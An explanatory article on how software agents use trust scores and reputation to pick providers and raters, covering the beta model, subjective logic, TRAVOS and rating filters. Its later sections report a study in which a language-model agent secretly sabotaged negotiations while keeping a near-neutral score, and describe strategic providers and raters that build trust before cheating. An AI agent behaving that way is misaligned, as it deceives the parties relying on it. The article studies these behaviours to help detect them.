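# How software agents decide whom to trust: reputation, ratings and the selection of services and peers

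## What problem do trust mechanisms solve for software agents?

Trust and reputation mechanisms estimate how reliable a potential partner will be. People use them when they check star ratings on a shopping site. Programs need them too when they buy services from, share files with or hand work to programs owned by strangers.

A program might have to buy a translation for its owner, a small exporter who needs a forty-page contract in Polish by the evening. It finds six services that offer the job at similar prices, but it has dealt with none of them. All six require payment in advance. The program cannot judge legal Polish, so the quality of the translation becomes clear only afterwards, perhaps when the customer in Kraków writes back with questions.

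Some of the six may simply be bad at the job. They run a weak model, or have never handled legal text, and no amount of goodwill would change that. The buyer then faces a problem of hidden quality: good providers exist, and it has to find them. But a service may also be perfectly able to translate the contract and choose not to bother. It could work carefully and check the result, or push the text once through the cheapest model available and keep the difference. That is a problem of hidden effort, and finding a capable provider doesn't end it, because the provider chooses afresh with every order. (Economists discuss the same pair as adverse selection and moral hazard.)

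Ratings help with both problems. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the basic idea as letting parties rate each other after a transaction, so that others can decide whether to deal with them, and they call the resulting incentive for good behaviour "a natural side effect". In some markets, that incentive is the main benefit. If all six translators are competent, ratings are useful only because the translators fear getting a bad one. That fear only influences a provider that expects to need its reputation later. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models such a provider, which at each point either pays for quality to protect its future business or cheats once, takes what it can and starts again with a penalised identity.

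So a mechanism can be good at detecting hidden quality but bad at detecting hidden effort. A translator's average rating over three years of orders is a good sign of competence, but it is unlikely to show that the translator started putting in less effort last week.

### The terms

An agent is a program that acts for an owner and chooses its own actions, including whom to deal with. The client, here the exporter's program, is the agent that must decide whether to rely on another. The provider is the agent, service or peer that the client may rely on. A rater is an agent that reports on a provider to others, truthfully or not.

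Trust problems arise in open systems, which agents with different owners can join and leave freely. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) explain why in *Trust in multi-agent systems*. Owners have different aims, so it is sensible to assume that each agent looks after its own interests. Several agents may offer the same web service but differ in speed or richness of output. A seller can also deliver poor goods, leave once paid, and rejoin under a new identity with no record against it. In a closed system, such as one company's warehouse robots, these problems need not arise because the designer can make every agent cooperative from the start.

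A trust score is one client's estimate of how likely a provider is to do what it agreed to do. A provider's reputation is a group's view of it, based on its members' pooled reports. The two can differ. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation", where the speaker has private knowledge that outweighs the public record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also treats reputation as the public history, but uses "trust" to mean the private threshold that a delegating agent sets for a given task. In that sense, an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the trust that a high-stakes job requires.

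### Is trust just a probability?

Most computational models of trust rely on a definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 described trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform some action. The truster must make this estimate before it can monitor the action (or without ever being able to), and the action must affect what the truster itself does. A client buying a translation into Polish fits this definition, because it pays before it sees the text and may never be able to judge the Polish.

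This definition is convenient for a program because it gives each provider a number between zero and one for each kind of task. The client can raise or lower the number after every delivery, rank the six services by it, and weigh it against the price and the loss a failed contract would cause. The beta model, a common way to calculate such a number, needs only counts of good and bad outcomes.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a probability alone leaves out the reasons for trust. On their account, a client that trusts a provider believes that the provider can do the job (competence), that the provider intends to do it and won't drop it halfway (willingness), and that the client needs the provider, or at least does better with it than without it (dependence). Circumstances also matter, since a willing and able translator still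 fails if its server goes down.

A program can compute this kind of trust too. Castelfranchi and Falcone obtain a degree of trust by multiplying the client's confidence in the provider's opportunity, ability and willingness, assuming that the three are independent. Ability accounts for the provider's hidden quality, and willingness for its hidden effort. Keeping these ratings separate lets the client see why its trust is low, which it could not learn from a single probability. Suppose it rates one translator at 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for willingness, another at 0.5 for ability and 0.9 for willingness, and both at 1 for opportunity. Each then has a degree of trust of 0.45. Holding back half the fee until delivery might help a good deal with the first translator, who is able but reluctant. It would not help with the second, who is eager but lacks ability, so the client should look elsewhere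 or try that translator on an easier text.

The economist Oliver Williamson wanted to drop the word "trust" from the analysis of commerce because he thought it added nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he is right if trust is only subjective probability, but they reply that without an account of where the probability comes from, nobody can explain which facts should change it. A father who worries about the young man walking his daughter home, for example, asks about the man's character, not the colour of his car. Jøsang gives the more practical answer that trust systems provide ways to collect, process and share evidence, which economic models of risk leave open. His answer is probably the better one for someone building a client agent, because it requires no theory of the provider's mind.

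Such a theory is hard to come by. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that models of the Castelfranchi and Falcone type take knowledge of other agents' motives for granted. The exporter's program can detect late files and clumsy sentences but not intentions, and a bad translation can look much the same whether the translator was lazy or incapable. This may be one reason why most models are numerical. In the main comparison table of *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011), 21 of the 25 models are purely numerical, although the two reviewers also saw cognitive models spreading. Stephen Marsh, whose 1994 thesis gave trust a numerical form, recalls in a later textbook on the site of eCampusOntario, a Canadian education body, that numbers were attractive because computers could use them, but adds that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion".

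Neither definition settles whether the client should go ahead. Jøsang separates *reliability trust*, the estimate, from *decision trust*, the willingness to depend on someone in a given situation, and illustrates the difference with an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, with the same opinion of the rope. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that some damage is too great to risk however unlikely it is, so a client may also need a fixed limit on what it is prepared to lose.

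### Why proof of identity is not enough

The six services could use cryptography, each presenting a certificate and signing its messages. The client would then know that the file came from the service it paid and that nobody altered it on the way, but it would learn nothing new about the quality of the Polish.

Jøsang explains the mismatch with a distinction that Rasmusson and Jansson drew in 1996. "Hard security", meaning authentication and access control, protects the owner of a resource against outsiders. The client instead needs protection from the resource itself, which may be harmful or worthless even when its provider is entitled to offer it. In an early example, banks told customers to look for the padlock in the web browser as a sign of a secure transaction, but phishing sites then appeared that displayed the padlock too.

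The protocols and standards available to today's language-model agents (agents whose decisions a large language model makes) leave the same gap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) lists several of them. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol covers discovery, messaging and task handling. Decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that need no central issuer, establish identity, and web certificates authenticate domains. None of these provides a record of how an agent has behaved. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) adds ownership, role and declared capabilities to the list of things to verify before an interaction. But a verified capability is evidence only of what a provider can do, and the provider that saves money on the exporter's contract has the capability. *SoK* (2026), a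 survey of the security of language-model agents in commerce, treats another agent's identity and its trustworthiness as two separate things to check.

An authority with rules and penalties can partly close the gap. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir discuss this "institutional" approach alongside the cryptographic one, and grant that it gives strong control. A platform can check that a file arrived on time and punish a seller that sent nothing. It is much harder to write a rule for whether the translation was good, because that depends on what the client wanted it for. Escrow has the same difficulty. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in February 2026, which lets a client lock up the payment until an evaluator approves the work. This stops the provider from taking the money without delivering, but somebody now has to find an evaluator who can read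 legal Polish and will judge the work honestly.

Trust mechanisms still need authentication, because a record of conduct has to attach to an identity. That record loses much of its value if providers can abandon an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one (whitewashing), or if one party secretly controls many raters (Sybil identities).

### From Marsh's thesis to agent markets

The computational study of trust more or less begins with Marsh's thesis *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), which aimed to build trust into an artificial agent so that it could reason about whom to work with. Earlier research on cooperating programs had largely assumed that agents could be trusted. Marsh cites a 1985 model that required all agents to be "known to be trustworthy" and calls such an assumption unreasonable. Online auctions soon introduced ratings to a mass public,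 with eBay as the standard example. In the 2000s, researchers developed many trust models for multi-agent systems, including Regret, which takes social relations between agents into account, and FIRE, which combines an agent's own dealings with what others report. From 2023, language-model agents began to plan, use tools and delegate work, and ways for them to trade followed. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computation within an ordinary web request. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, defines public registries for the identity and reputation of agents.

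### Evidence, and who keeps it

A client can draw on four kinds of evidence about a provider. Jøsang observes that direct experience, the outcomes of the client's own past dealings with the provider, usually counts for most. The exporter's program has no such experience. It can use reports from raters instead, as 20 of the 25 models in Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's table do, but then it must also decide whether to trust the raters.

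A provider's social position, meaning the group it belongs to and whom it works with, can be evidence of whether to trust it. Jøsang cites work by Steven Tadelis on how a newcomer inherits the reputation of its group. Marsh's thesis opens with the example of a driver stranded on the motorway, who readily accepts help from a stranger in garage overalls with a pick-up truck but hesitates over one in jeans with an old Volkswagen. Software agents can fake such signs easily, since any service can describe itself as a specialist in legal translation. A useful signal of position therefore has to rest on relations that are hard to fake. Collecting data on those relations takes effort, and only two of the 25 models try to do it.

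Certificates are the remaining kind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes signed credentials in which a third party attests to a specific capability, such as a passed examination in legal Polish in the exporter's case. These credentials are most useful in a cold start, when nobody has yet dealt with the provider. But a credential is only as reliable as its issuer, and it is far better evidence of hidden quality than of the effort the provider will put into the next order.

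Someone also has to store the ratings. With a central store, every rater reports to one operator, which computes a single public score. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe how eBay users mark each deal positive, neutral or negative, and the site adds up the marks and displays the total with coloured stars. A new client can look up any provider immediately. Gatta and colleagues note that platforms can also suspend accounts, keep transaction histories and require verified means of payment, all of which make a bad record harder to escape. The drawbacks are that everyone has to trust the operator and everyone gets the same score. Jøsang warns that a shared score depends on shared standards. All users agree that a file with a virus in it is bad, but they disagree about music, and a score that mixes taste with reliability will mislead. For example, a translator who is good at advertising slogans could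 top the public ranking and still be the wrong choice for a contract.

With distributed storage, each agent keeps its own ratings and asks others for theirs. Trust is then private and subjective, so a client can fit it to its own purposes, and there is no single operator that could be corrupted or fail. But the client has to find raters who know the provider, use time and messages to ask them, and judge how far to believe each answer, often with only a handful of reports. Public blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 fall between the two arrangements. They offer one shared record that anyone can read, but no platform operator checks who is behind each identity.

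## How can an agent judge a provider from its own experience?

Direct experience is the only evidence a client can collect without relying on anyone else's word. Suppose the exporter's program has bought eight short translations from one of the six services, and seven were good and one was bad. The program needs an estimate of how likely the ninth is to be good. The obvious estimate, the fraction of good deliveries so far (7/8, or 0.875), puts far too much trust in small samples, since it would have given the service a perfect 1 after a single good delivery.

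The usual remedy is the beta model, which *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed for online commerce. Many later trust models use or extend it.

### From counts to a score

The model assumes that the provider has a fixed but unknown probability θ of doing a job well, as if each job were the toss of a biased coin. The client represents its opinion as a curve over the values of θ from 0 to 1, which is higher where a value is more plausible.

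Before the first delivery the client has no reason to prefer one value to another, so the curve is flat (a uniform prior). Then the outcomes arrive. For any given θ, the chance of a particular run of r good and s bad outcomes is θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ, because each good outcome contributes a factor of θ and each bad one a factor of 1 − θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the old curve by this chance and rescales the result so that the area under it is 1. Since the old curve was flat, the new one has the shape θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ. Statisticians call it a beta distribution with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). That mean is the trust score:

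(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Seven good outcomes and one bad one give an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the average of the beta curve, which peaks at 7/8. Updating the curve with a new outcome gives another beta curve, so the client only has to store the counts of good and bad outcomes.

The extra 1 and 2 in the formula come from the flat prior, which has the same effect as two imaginary deliveries, one good and one bad. At a cold start the client has only these two, so the score is 0.5. The first real delivery raises the score to 0.67 if it is good and lowers it to 0.33 if it is bad. After a hundred real deliveries, the imaginary ones have little effect on the score.

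A client that knows something about the market can start from a different score. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets the starting values of α and β as the successes and failures that the client expected beforehand. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, use the community's average, or base rate, as the expectation. With a base rate a, the score becomes (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2). If nine in ten deliveries in the translation market are good, a newcomer starts at 0.9, and a bad first delivery lowers its score to 0.6. The operator can also change the starting value to make entry easier or harder. A high starting value helps honest newcomers but makes whitewashing more attractive.

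### How sure is the score?

A client that has had one success in two orders gives its provider a score of 2/4, and a client that has had fifty successes in a hundred gives 51/102. Both scores are 0.5, but the first client knows almost nothing about its provider, while the second has good reason to think that its provider fails half the time. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, argue that a client therefore needs a second number, so that it can screen out providers it knows too little about, even if their scores are good.

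*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) presents TRAVOS, a trust model for programs that share computing resources. TRAVOS measures confidence in a score as the share of the area under the beta curve that lies within a margin ε of that score. With ε = 0.1, after one success and one failure, the curve is 6θ(1 − θ), and the area under it between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.648 − 0.352, or about 0.30. After fifty of each, the area over the same range is about 0.96. For the exporter's translator, with seven good results and one bad, the confidence is 0.58, so there is a 42% chance that its true success rate lies outside the range from 0.7 to 0.9. A TRAVOS client whose confidence falls below a set minimum asks other agents for their reports. The designer has to choose both the minimum and ε, and a wider margin gives higher confidence from the same data.

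Subjective logic, a calculus that Jøsang developed, makes the doubt part of the score. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, and the beta counts supply all three:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

For the translator this gives a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A stranger gets 0, 0 and 1. The provider with one success in two has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the one with fifty in a hundred has an uncertainty of 0.02. If the client needs a single number, it multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief: b + au. With a base rate of one half, the translator gets 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, exactly the beta score. The conversion works in both directions, so an opinion contains the same evidence as the beta model. Subjective logic adds an explicit measure of uncertainty and rules for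 passing opinions from one agent to another.

In subjective logic, the uncertainty u depends only on the number of outcomes. Wang and colleagues want a client to be less certain when the outcomes conflict, so they define certainty as half the total area between the beta curve and the flat line it started from. On their measure, two good outcomes give a certainty of 0.38, but one good and one bad give 0.19. Subjective logic assigns both records an uncertainty of 0.5. The two measures differ largely in purpose, since u measures the amount of evidence and their certainty measures how far the evidence has narrowed down θ.

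### Forgetting

The score described so far gives an outcome from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If a translator delivers twenty good files and then five bad ones, its score is 21/27, or 0.78, which is still fairly high despite the recent failures.

Jøsang and Ismail deal with this through a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the client multiplies both counts by λ. A success therefore changes r to λr + 1 and s to λs, and a failure changes r to λr and s to λs + 1. An outcome from n orders ago has a weight of λⁿ. With λ = 0.8, twenty successes bring r to only 4.94. The five failures then reduce r to 1.62 and raise s to 3.36, so the score is 2.62/6.98, or about 0.38.

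| Record | Score without forgetting | Score with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| then 1 failure | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| then 3 failures | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| then 5 failures | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The first two rows show the drawback of decay. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that strong certainty can become impossible, because the two counts together never exceed 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.8 that limit is five outcomes. Even after a thousand perfect deliveries, the score cannot exceed 6/7, or 0.86, and the TRAVOS confidence in it stays at about 0.58, no better than after the exporter's first eight orders. The score also becomes so sensitive to recent outcomes that a client that rejects anyone scoring below 0.75 would drop an excellent translator after a single bad file.

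Whether forgetting old outcomes helps depends on how the provider changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a provider that moves between four hidden states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When the provider almost never changed state, the client did best by forgetting nothing. This was also true when the provider changed state more often than not, because the last few outcomes are then a poor guide to the next one and the long-run average is a better guess. Forgetting is useful between these extremes, when a provider changes occasionally and then stays changed for a while.

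One rule of thumb sets λ to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of outcomes over which a provider's behaviour stays roughly constant, so λ = 0.8 suits a provider that is steady for about five orders. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the rule comes with no method for estimating m. Wang and colleagues instead let the client learn how much weight to give the past. Their method uses the provider's past record to forecast its behaviour, compares the forecast with what the provider has just done, and gives the past more weight when the forecast was accurate. In their simulations, the method tracked frequently changing agents without manual parameter tuning. They also tested it on sales data from Amazon Marketplace.

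Jøsang and Ismail's rule shrinks the counts only when a new outcome arrives, so a translator that the client last used a year ago keeps its old score. Jøsang and Haller instead shrink the counts once per time period, so an idle provider's score drifts back to the base rate. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a trust estimator for agents that pool sensor data. It also holds that uncertainty should grow without new measurements, and one of its methods gradually moves the beta parameters back towards the prior. Reducing the weight of old evidence as time passes seems the safer default for software, since the owner may have replaced the program since the client last used it.

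### Grades instead of good or bad

A translation can be accurate but late, or fine except for one clause. Jøsang and Ismail let the client split such an outcome, so that a half-satisfactory delivery adds 0.5 to the counts of both good and bad outcomes. They also let the client give valuable orders more weight than trivial ones. But splitting loses information, because ten mediocre translations give the same score, 0.5, as five superb ones and five useless ones.

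Jøsang and Haller avoid this by keeping one count for each grade. With k grades, the client estimates the probability of grade i as

(Rᵢ + C·aᵢ) / (C + total number of ratings)

where Rᵢ is the number of times the provider received grade i, aᵢ is the grade's base rate, and C is the weight of the prior, normally 2. The curve behind this formula is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With two grades and equal base rates, the formula reduces to the beta score.

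Suppose there are five grades, each with a base rate of 0.2. If the first translator has ten middling ratings, the middle grade gets a probability of 10.4/12, or 0.87, and every other grade gets 0.03. If the second has five ratings at the bottom and five at the top, each of those two grades gets 0.45. The exporter can accept a middling contract but not a useless one, so the first translator's 3% risk of the lowest grade is far better than the second's 45%. If the client averages the grades into a single score, both translators get 0.5 again and the client can't distinguish them.

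A flat prior over k grades would require C = k, but C is kept at 2 so that the evidence quickly outweighs the prior, however fine the scale is. Jøsang and Haller give the example of a scale with a hundred grades. If the client saw the same grade a hundred times in a row, the probability of that grade under a flat prior would still be only about one half.

### One score for each task

The client should not assume that a translator that has translated slogans well will also translate contracts well. Jøsang uses the word "scope" for the purpose for which trust holds, and the simplest way to respect scope is to keep separate counts for each kind of task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes that public records use a portfolio of credentials tied to particular contexts instead of a single score.

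Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured the gain from judging language-model agents separately for each kind of task. They took the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and found that different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music. Sending every task to the best agent overall succeeded 48.8% of the time, and choosing the best agent for each app raised that to 54.2%. Xia and Wang chose the best agents and scored them on the same runs, which favors choosing by app, so the real gain may be smaller. The agents also ran on older models such as GPT-4o. However, the 14 agents were fairly similar to one another, and choosing by task should help more in a market of real specialists.

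A client that keeps a separate score for each kind of task has less evidence for each score. Eight orders spread evenly across four kinds of text give only two outcomes per kind, which is very little to judge by. The client can also use evidence from related tasks, for example by counting each success with a commercial letter as a tenth of a success with a contract. In a simulation with only one observed run per skill, Xia and Wang found that sharing evidence between related skills reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107. Sharing evidence between unrelated skills slightly reduced accuracy.

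Borrowing evidence from other tasks can also mislead badly. In a test on the AppWorld data, an agent with a perfect record in note-taking and no record in phone tasks won the phone tasks, even when its note-taking record was a single success. This happens because Xia and Wang's estimate is a weighted average with no prior, so when all the evidence is borrowed, the discount cancels out and the borrowed score counts in full. They prevent this by borrowing only for agents with at least one direct result in the task. The beta model's prior would also reduce the effect, since one success at a tenth of its weight gives 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, barely above a stranger's score.

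### When the assumptions fail

The beta model's arithmetic is sound if the client can observe each outcome, the outcomes are independent, and θ stays the same. Software providers can break all three conditions.

Observation is the least discussed of these and perhaps the most troublesome, because the counts r and s require a verdict on every order. Xia and Wang could use the benchmark's programs to check whether an agent had completed its task, but the exporter's program cannot read legal Polish. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), where agents keep beta scores of their peers, a local watchdog judges what each peer sends, and the watchdog may be a language model. If such a judge recognises every good translation but also passes three in ten of the bad ones, a translator that is good 60% of the time will appear to be good 72% of the time. More orders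 will make the client more confident in that figure without correcting the error.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, show how this can happen when an agent hides its bad conduct. They had five language-model agents negotiate in 20 successive games, with one agent secretly trying to prevent any deal. After each game the agents reported how much good and bad behaviour they had seen in each of the others, and a beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.9 turned the reports into scores. In the main experiments, the honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Yet its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 given to a stranger, while the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents had reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the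 others. A client that chose the highest-scoring of the five would usually have avoided the saboteur, but one that rejected only scores below 0.4 would have kept dealing with it.

Outcomes are not independent when they have a common cause. If the exporter splits a fifty-page manual into fifty orders and sends them all on one afternoon, the same model with the same settings handles every page. Fifty good pages may then be closer to one success than to fifty. Counting them as fifty may still give about the right score, but the confidence will be far too high. Sarker and colleagues normalise the evidence from each game before adding it, which prevents one long game from dominating the record. The exporter could similarly count the batch as a single order.

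The assumption that θ is constant is the one researchers most readily admit is false. Teacy and colleagues call it unsafe in many cases and leave removing it to future work. A software update is the simplest way for it to fail. If the translator's owner switches to a cheaper model, the success rate might fall overnight from 0.95 to 0.6. Forgetting lets the client adjust after a few bad orders, as long as the new rate holds for a while. If the provider publishes version numbers, the client could do better by sharply cutting the old counts whenever the version changes, without waiting for failures.

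A strategic provider is harder to deal with because its behaviour depends on the record the client keeps. It can work carefully until its score is high and then cheat on a large order, so its earlier successes are no longer evidence about the next job. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an agent's trustworthiness does not depend on rewards or penalties and that it treats all its partners alike. Forgetting helps a client notice the cheating sooner, but it also lets the provider regain a good score faster. At λ = 0.8, the translator that had fallen to 0.38 after five failures needs only six good deliveries to get back above 0.7.

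## How should an agent use what others report?

A client that has never used a provider has no counts of its own, but other clients may have some. Suppose the exporter's program asks three of them about one translator. Rater A reports 12 good deliveries and 9 bad ones, rater B reports 1 and 4, and rater C reports 3 and 4. If all three are honest, the program can add their counts and treat the 33 deliveries as its own.

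The totals are 16 good and 17 bad. The beta model adds 1 to each count for its flat prior and gives a score of 17/35, or 0.49. Taken separately, the three reports would give 0.57, 0.29 and 0.44, which average 0.43. The pooled score is higher because A reported 21 of the 33 deliveries and therefore has the most influence. Pooling also makes the client more certain. The chance that the true success rate lies within 0.1 of the score rises from about two thirds with A's report alone to about three quarters with all three.

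The client should add the prior only once, however many raters there are. An illustration in the 2005 TRAVOS paper by Teacy and colleagues mistakenly adds it once per rater and gets 19 and 20, although the paper's own formulas give 17 and 18. The score barely changes there, but suppose that twenty raters have each had one good delivery. With a single prior the score is 21/22, or 0.95, but adding a prior for every rater puts in twenty imaginary failures and lowers the score to 40/60, or 0.67.

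Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, give two conditions under which pooled reports are as good as the client's own experience: the provider must treat all clients alike, and the raters must tell the truth. The first fails if a translator uses its best model for a big law firm and its cheapest for the exporter, because the law firm's honest report then misleads the exporter. The second fails if a rater praises a business partner or runs down a competitor. Honest raters must also mean the same thing by a good delivery, which is doubtful if one of them only wanted the gist of a letter.

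A client can also count the same experience twice. Suppose C has talked to A and adds A's deliveries to its own, so that it reports 15 good and 13 bad. The client now counts 54 deliveries when only 33 took place, and the score rises to 0.52, even though nobody has lied. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, warn that double counting leads to rumours, where agents hold opinions about others only because they heard them from someone. Under their rule, an agent may pass on what it learned from its own dealings, but never the overall opinion it formed with other agents' help.

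### Discarding reports far from the majority

If an agent simply adds up reports, a dishonest rater can have as much influence as it wants. Even if a hundred genuine reports are all bad, a rater that invents a million successes can lift the provider's score to about 0.9999.

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter for unfair ratings to the beta model. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen explain the filter in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. It draws a beta curve for each rater from that rater's reports alone. If the provider's pooled score falls far out in one of the curve's tails, for example below the 1% point or above the 99% point, the client discards that rater's reports.

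In the example, B's reports are much more negative than the others', but the pooled score of 0.49 lies at about the 88% point of B's curve, so B stays in. The curve is wide because B has seen only five deliveries, and a run of bad luck could easily explain their results. The method sensibly tolerates disagreement from raters who have seen little.

Now suppose B exaggerates and claims 20 good deliveries and 80 bad ones. The pooled score falls to 36/130, or 0.28, and only about 0.2% of A's curve lies below that. The filter therefore throws out A, which was honest, and keeps B.

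Zhang and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated market with 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days, and varied the share of lying buyers from 20% to 80%. When half the buyers lied, the filter identified honest buyers at a rate close to chance, and when more than half lied, it did much worse. They explain the failure at one half using the example of an honest seller. Truthful buyers report successes and liars report failures, so the pooled score settles near 0.5. Because that score is far from what either group reported, the filter discards everybody.

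The filter can also go wrong when all the ratings are fair. After 500 good deliveries and no bad ones, a seller's pooled score is 0.998. If a rater has reported only one, two or three good deliveries, the 99% point of its curve lies below that score, so the filter treats the rater as dishonest even though it agrees with everyone else. A one-sided test, or a minimum number of reports before the filter applies, would presumably avoid this error.

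No adjustment of the cut-offs would solve two cases that Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. In the first, a provider may behave unusually towards a few clients, whose reports are then rare but true. In the second, a provider has just arrived and nobody has dealt with it, so every report about it, and therefore the majority opinion, is invented.

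### Judging a rater by its record

An agent can instead judge a rater by how its earlier reports turned out, ignoring what other raters think. If B called five translators reliable and the exporter's program then got good results from them, B's next report deserves some weight, whether or not other raters agree with it. TRAVOS does this in two steps.

The first step estimates how accurate the rater's current report is likely to be. The client turns the report into a score between 0 and 1 and finds which of several equal ranges, or bins, contains it. With five bins, A's report of 12 good and 9 bad deliveries scores 0.57 and falls in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The client then looks up every earlier case in which A gave it a report in that bin, about any provider, and the client went on to deal with that provider. It counts how many of those dealings went well and how many went badly, and draws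 a beta curve from the two counts. The share of the area under the curve that lies inside the bin is A's accuracy, written ρ.

A client rarely sees the same report twice, so it has to group similar reports into bins and treat them as alike. Wider bins allow for more error, and with very wide bins almost every rater eventually looks accurate.

The second step weakens the report according to ρ. The client takes the mean E and the standard deviation σ of the rater's beta curve and moves both towards those of the flat curve, which stands for knowing nothing:

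E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

It then works out which beta curve has the new mean and standard deviation, and subtracts the prior to get back to counts:

good = E′²(1 − E′)/σ′² − E′ − 1

bad = E′(1 − E′)²/σ′² − (1 − E′) − 1

These adjusted counts go into the pool in place of the ones the rater reported. The table shows the result of applying both steps to A's report, for four different histories between A and the client.

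| The client's dealings after similar reports from A | Accuracy ρ | A's 12 good and 9 bad count as |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.5 good, 0.4 bad |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.51 | 2.0 good, 1.6 bad |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.96 | 10 good, 7.6 bad |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.03 | 0.06 good, 0.05 bad |

The client counts 21 deliveries reported by a stranger as about one. Even after ten dealings that match what A reported perfectly, the client gives the report less than a fifth of its full weight, because ten outcomes are not much evidence of A's reliability. In the last row, the providers that A described as middling turned out to be very good, so the client almost ignores A's report.

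Adjusting the standard deviation stops the rater with a million invented successes from swaying the client. If the client has no history with that rater, ρ is 0.2, and the million successes shrink to 1.1 good deliveries and 0.4 bad ones. Multiplying the counts by ρ would have left 200,000 successes. Teacy and colleagues also adjust the mean because otherwise the client would believe an unreliable rater when no reliable one was available to balance it.

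A rater that lies and a rater that gets better service than the client both end up with a low ρ, because the method doesn't take into account why a report was wrong. This is the right result for the client in both cases, though it is a little unfair to the second rater.

### How well does TRAVOS work?

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the beta model plus the majority filter in a simulated market with 20 raters and 101 providers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate raters reported their true counts. Noisy raters added random error. Lying raters tried to mislead as much as possible, for example by reporting a success rate of 0.9 as 0.1. The client had to estimate all 101 success rates from reports alone. The experimenters measured the average error over 50 runs, for clients with between 0 and 200 past dealings with each rater. The benchmark was a client that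 estimates 0.5 for every provider, which is wrong by 0.25 on average.

When some or all of the raters lied, TRAVOS never had a higher error than the filter. Its error also fell as the client gained experience of the raters, while the filter's error stayed the same because the filter does not learn from past dealings. With ten liars among the 20 raters, both methods still beat the benchmark. With 20 liars, both did worse than a client that had asked nobody, though TRAVOS did so by a smaller margin. The filter did slightly better than TRAVOS only when all the raters were noisy and the client had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Random errors cancel out across raters, so the majority was a good guide in that case.

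In a further test, the client also had its own dealings with the providers. When half the raters lied and the client had only ten past dealings with each rater, using their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than relying on its own experience alone. This effect disappeared at 20 dealings with each rater, but the exporter's program may never hear from the same rater that many times.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness. In their market, where 30% of buyers lied, the majority filter spotted liars much better than TRAVOS did during the first ten days, when buyers had little experience to judge raters by. TRAVOS overtook it only after about a month. When sellers behaved honestly at first and then cheated, TRAVOS's ability to recognise lying raters fell almost to the level of guessing. This is probably because TRAVOS assumes that providers behave consistently, so a rater that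 had truthfully praised a seller looks like a liar once the seller changes.

The model that did best overall gives each rater a private score, based on how well its ratings match the buyer's, and a public score, based on how well they match everyone's. It relies more on the private score as the buyer and rater gain shared experience. It compares two ratings only if they date from about the same time, which protects honest raters when a seller changes. The model's designers ran this comparison and tuned its settings for the best result, so its winning margin deserves some caution, but starting with the majority and moving to the rater's record seems sound.

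All these simulated liars use a fixed strategy. Zhang (2013) notes in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* that models whose designers claimed they were highly effective have since proved vulnerable to more intelligent attacks. A rater that knows how TRAVOS works could report truthfully on small matters for months, then lie once about a provider it owns.

### Finding witnesses and combining their testimony

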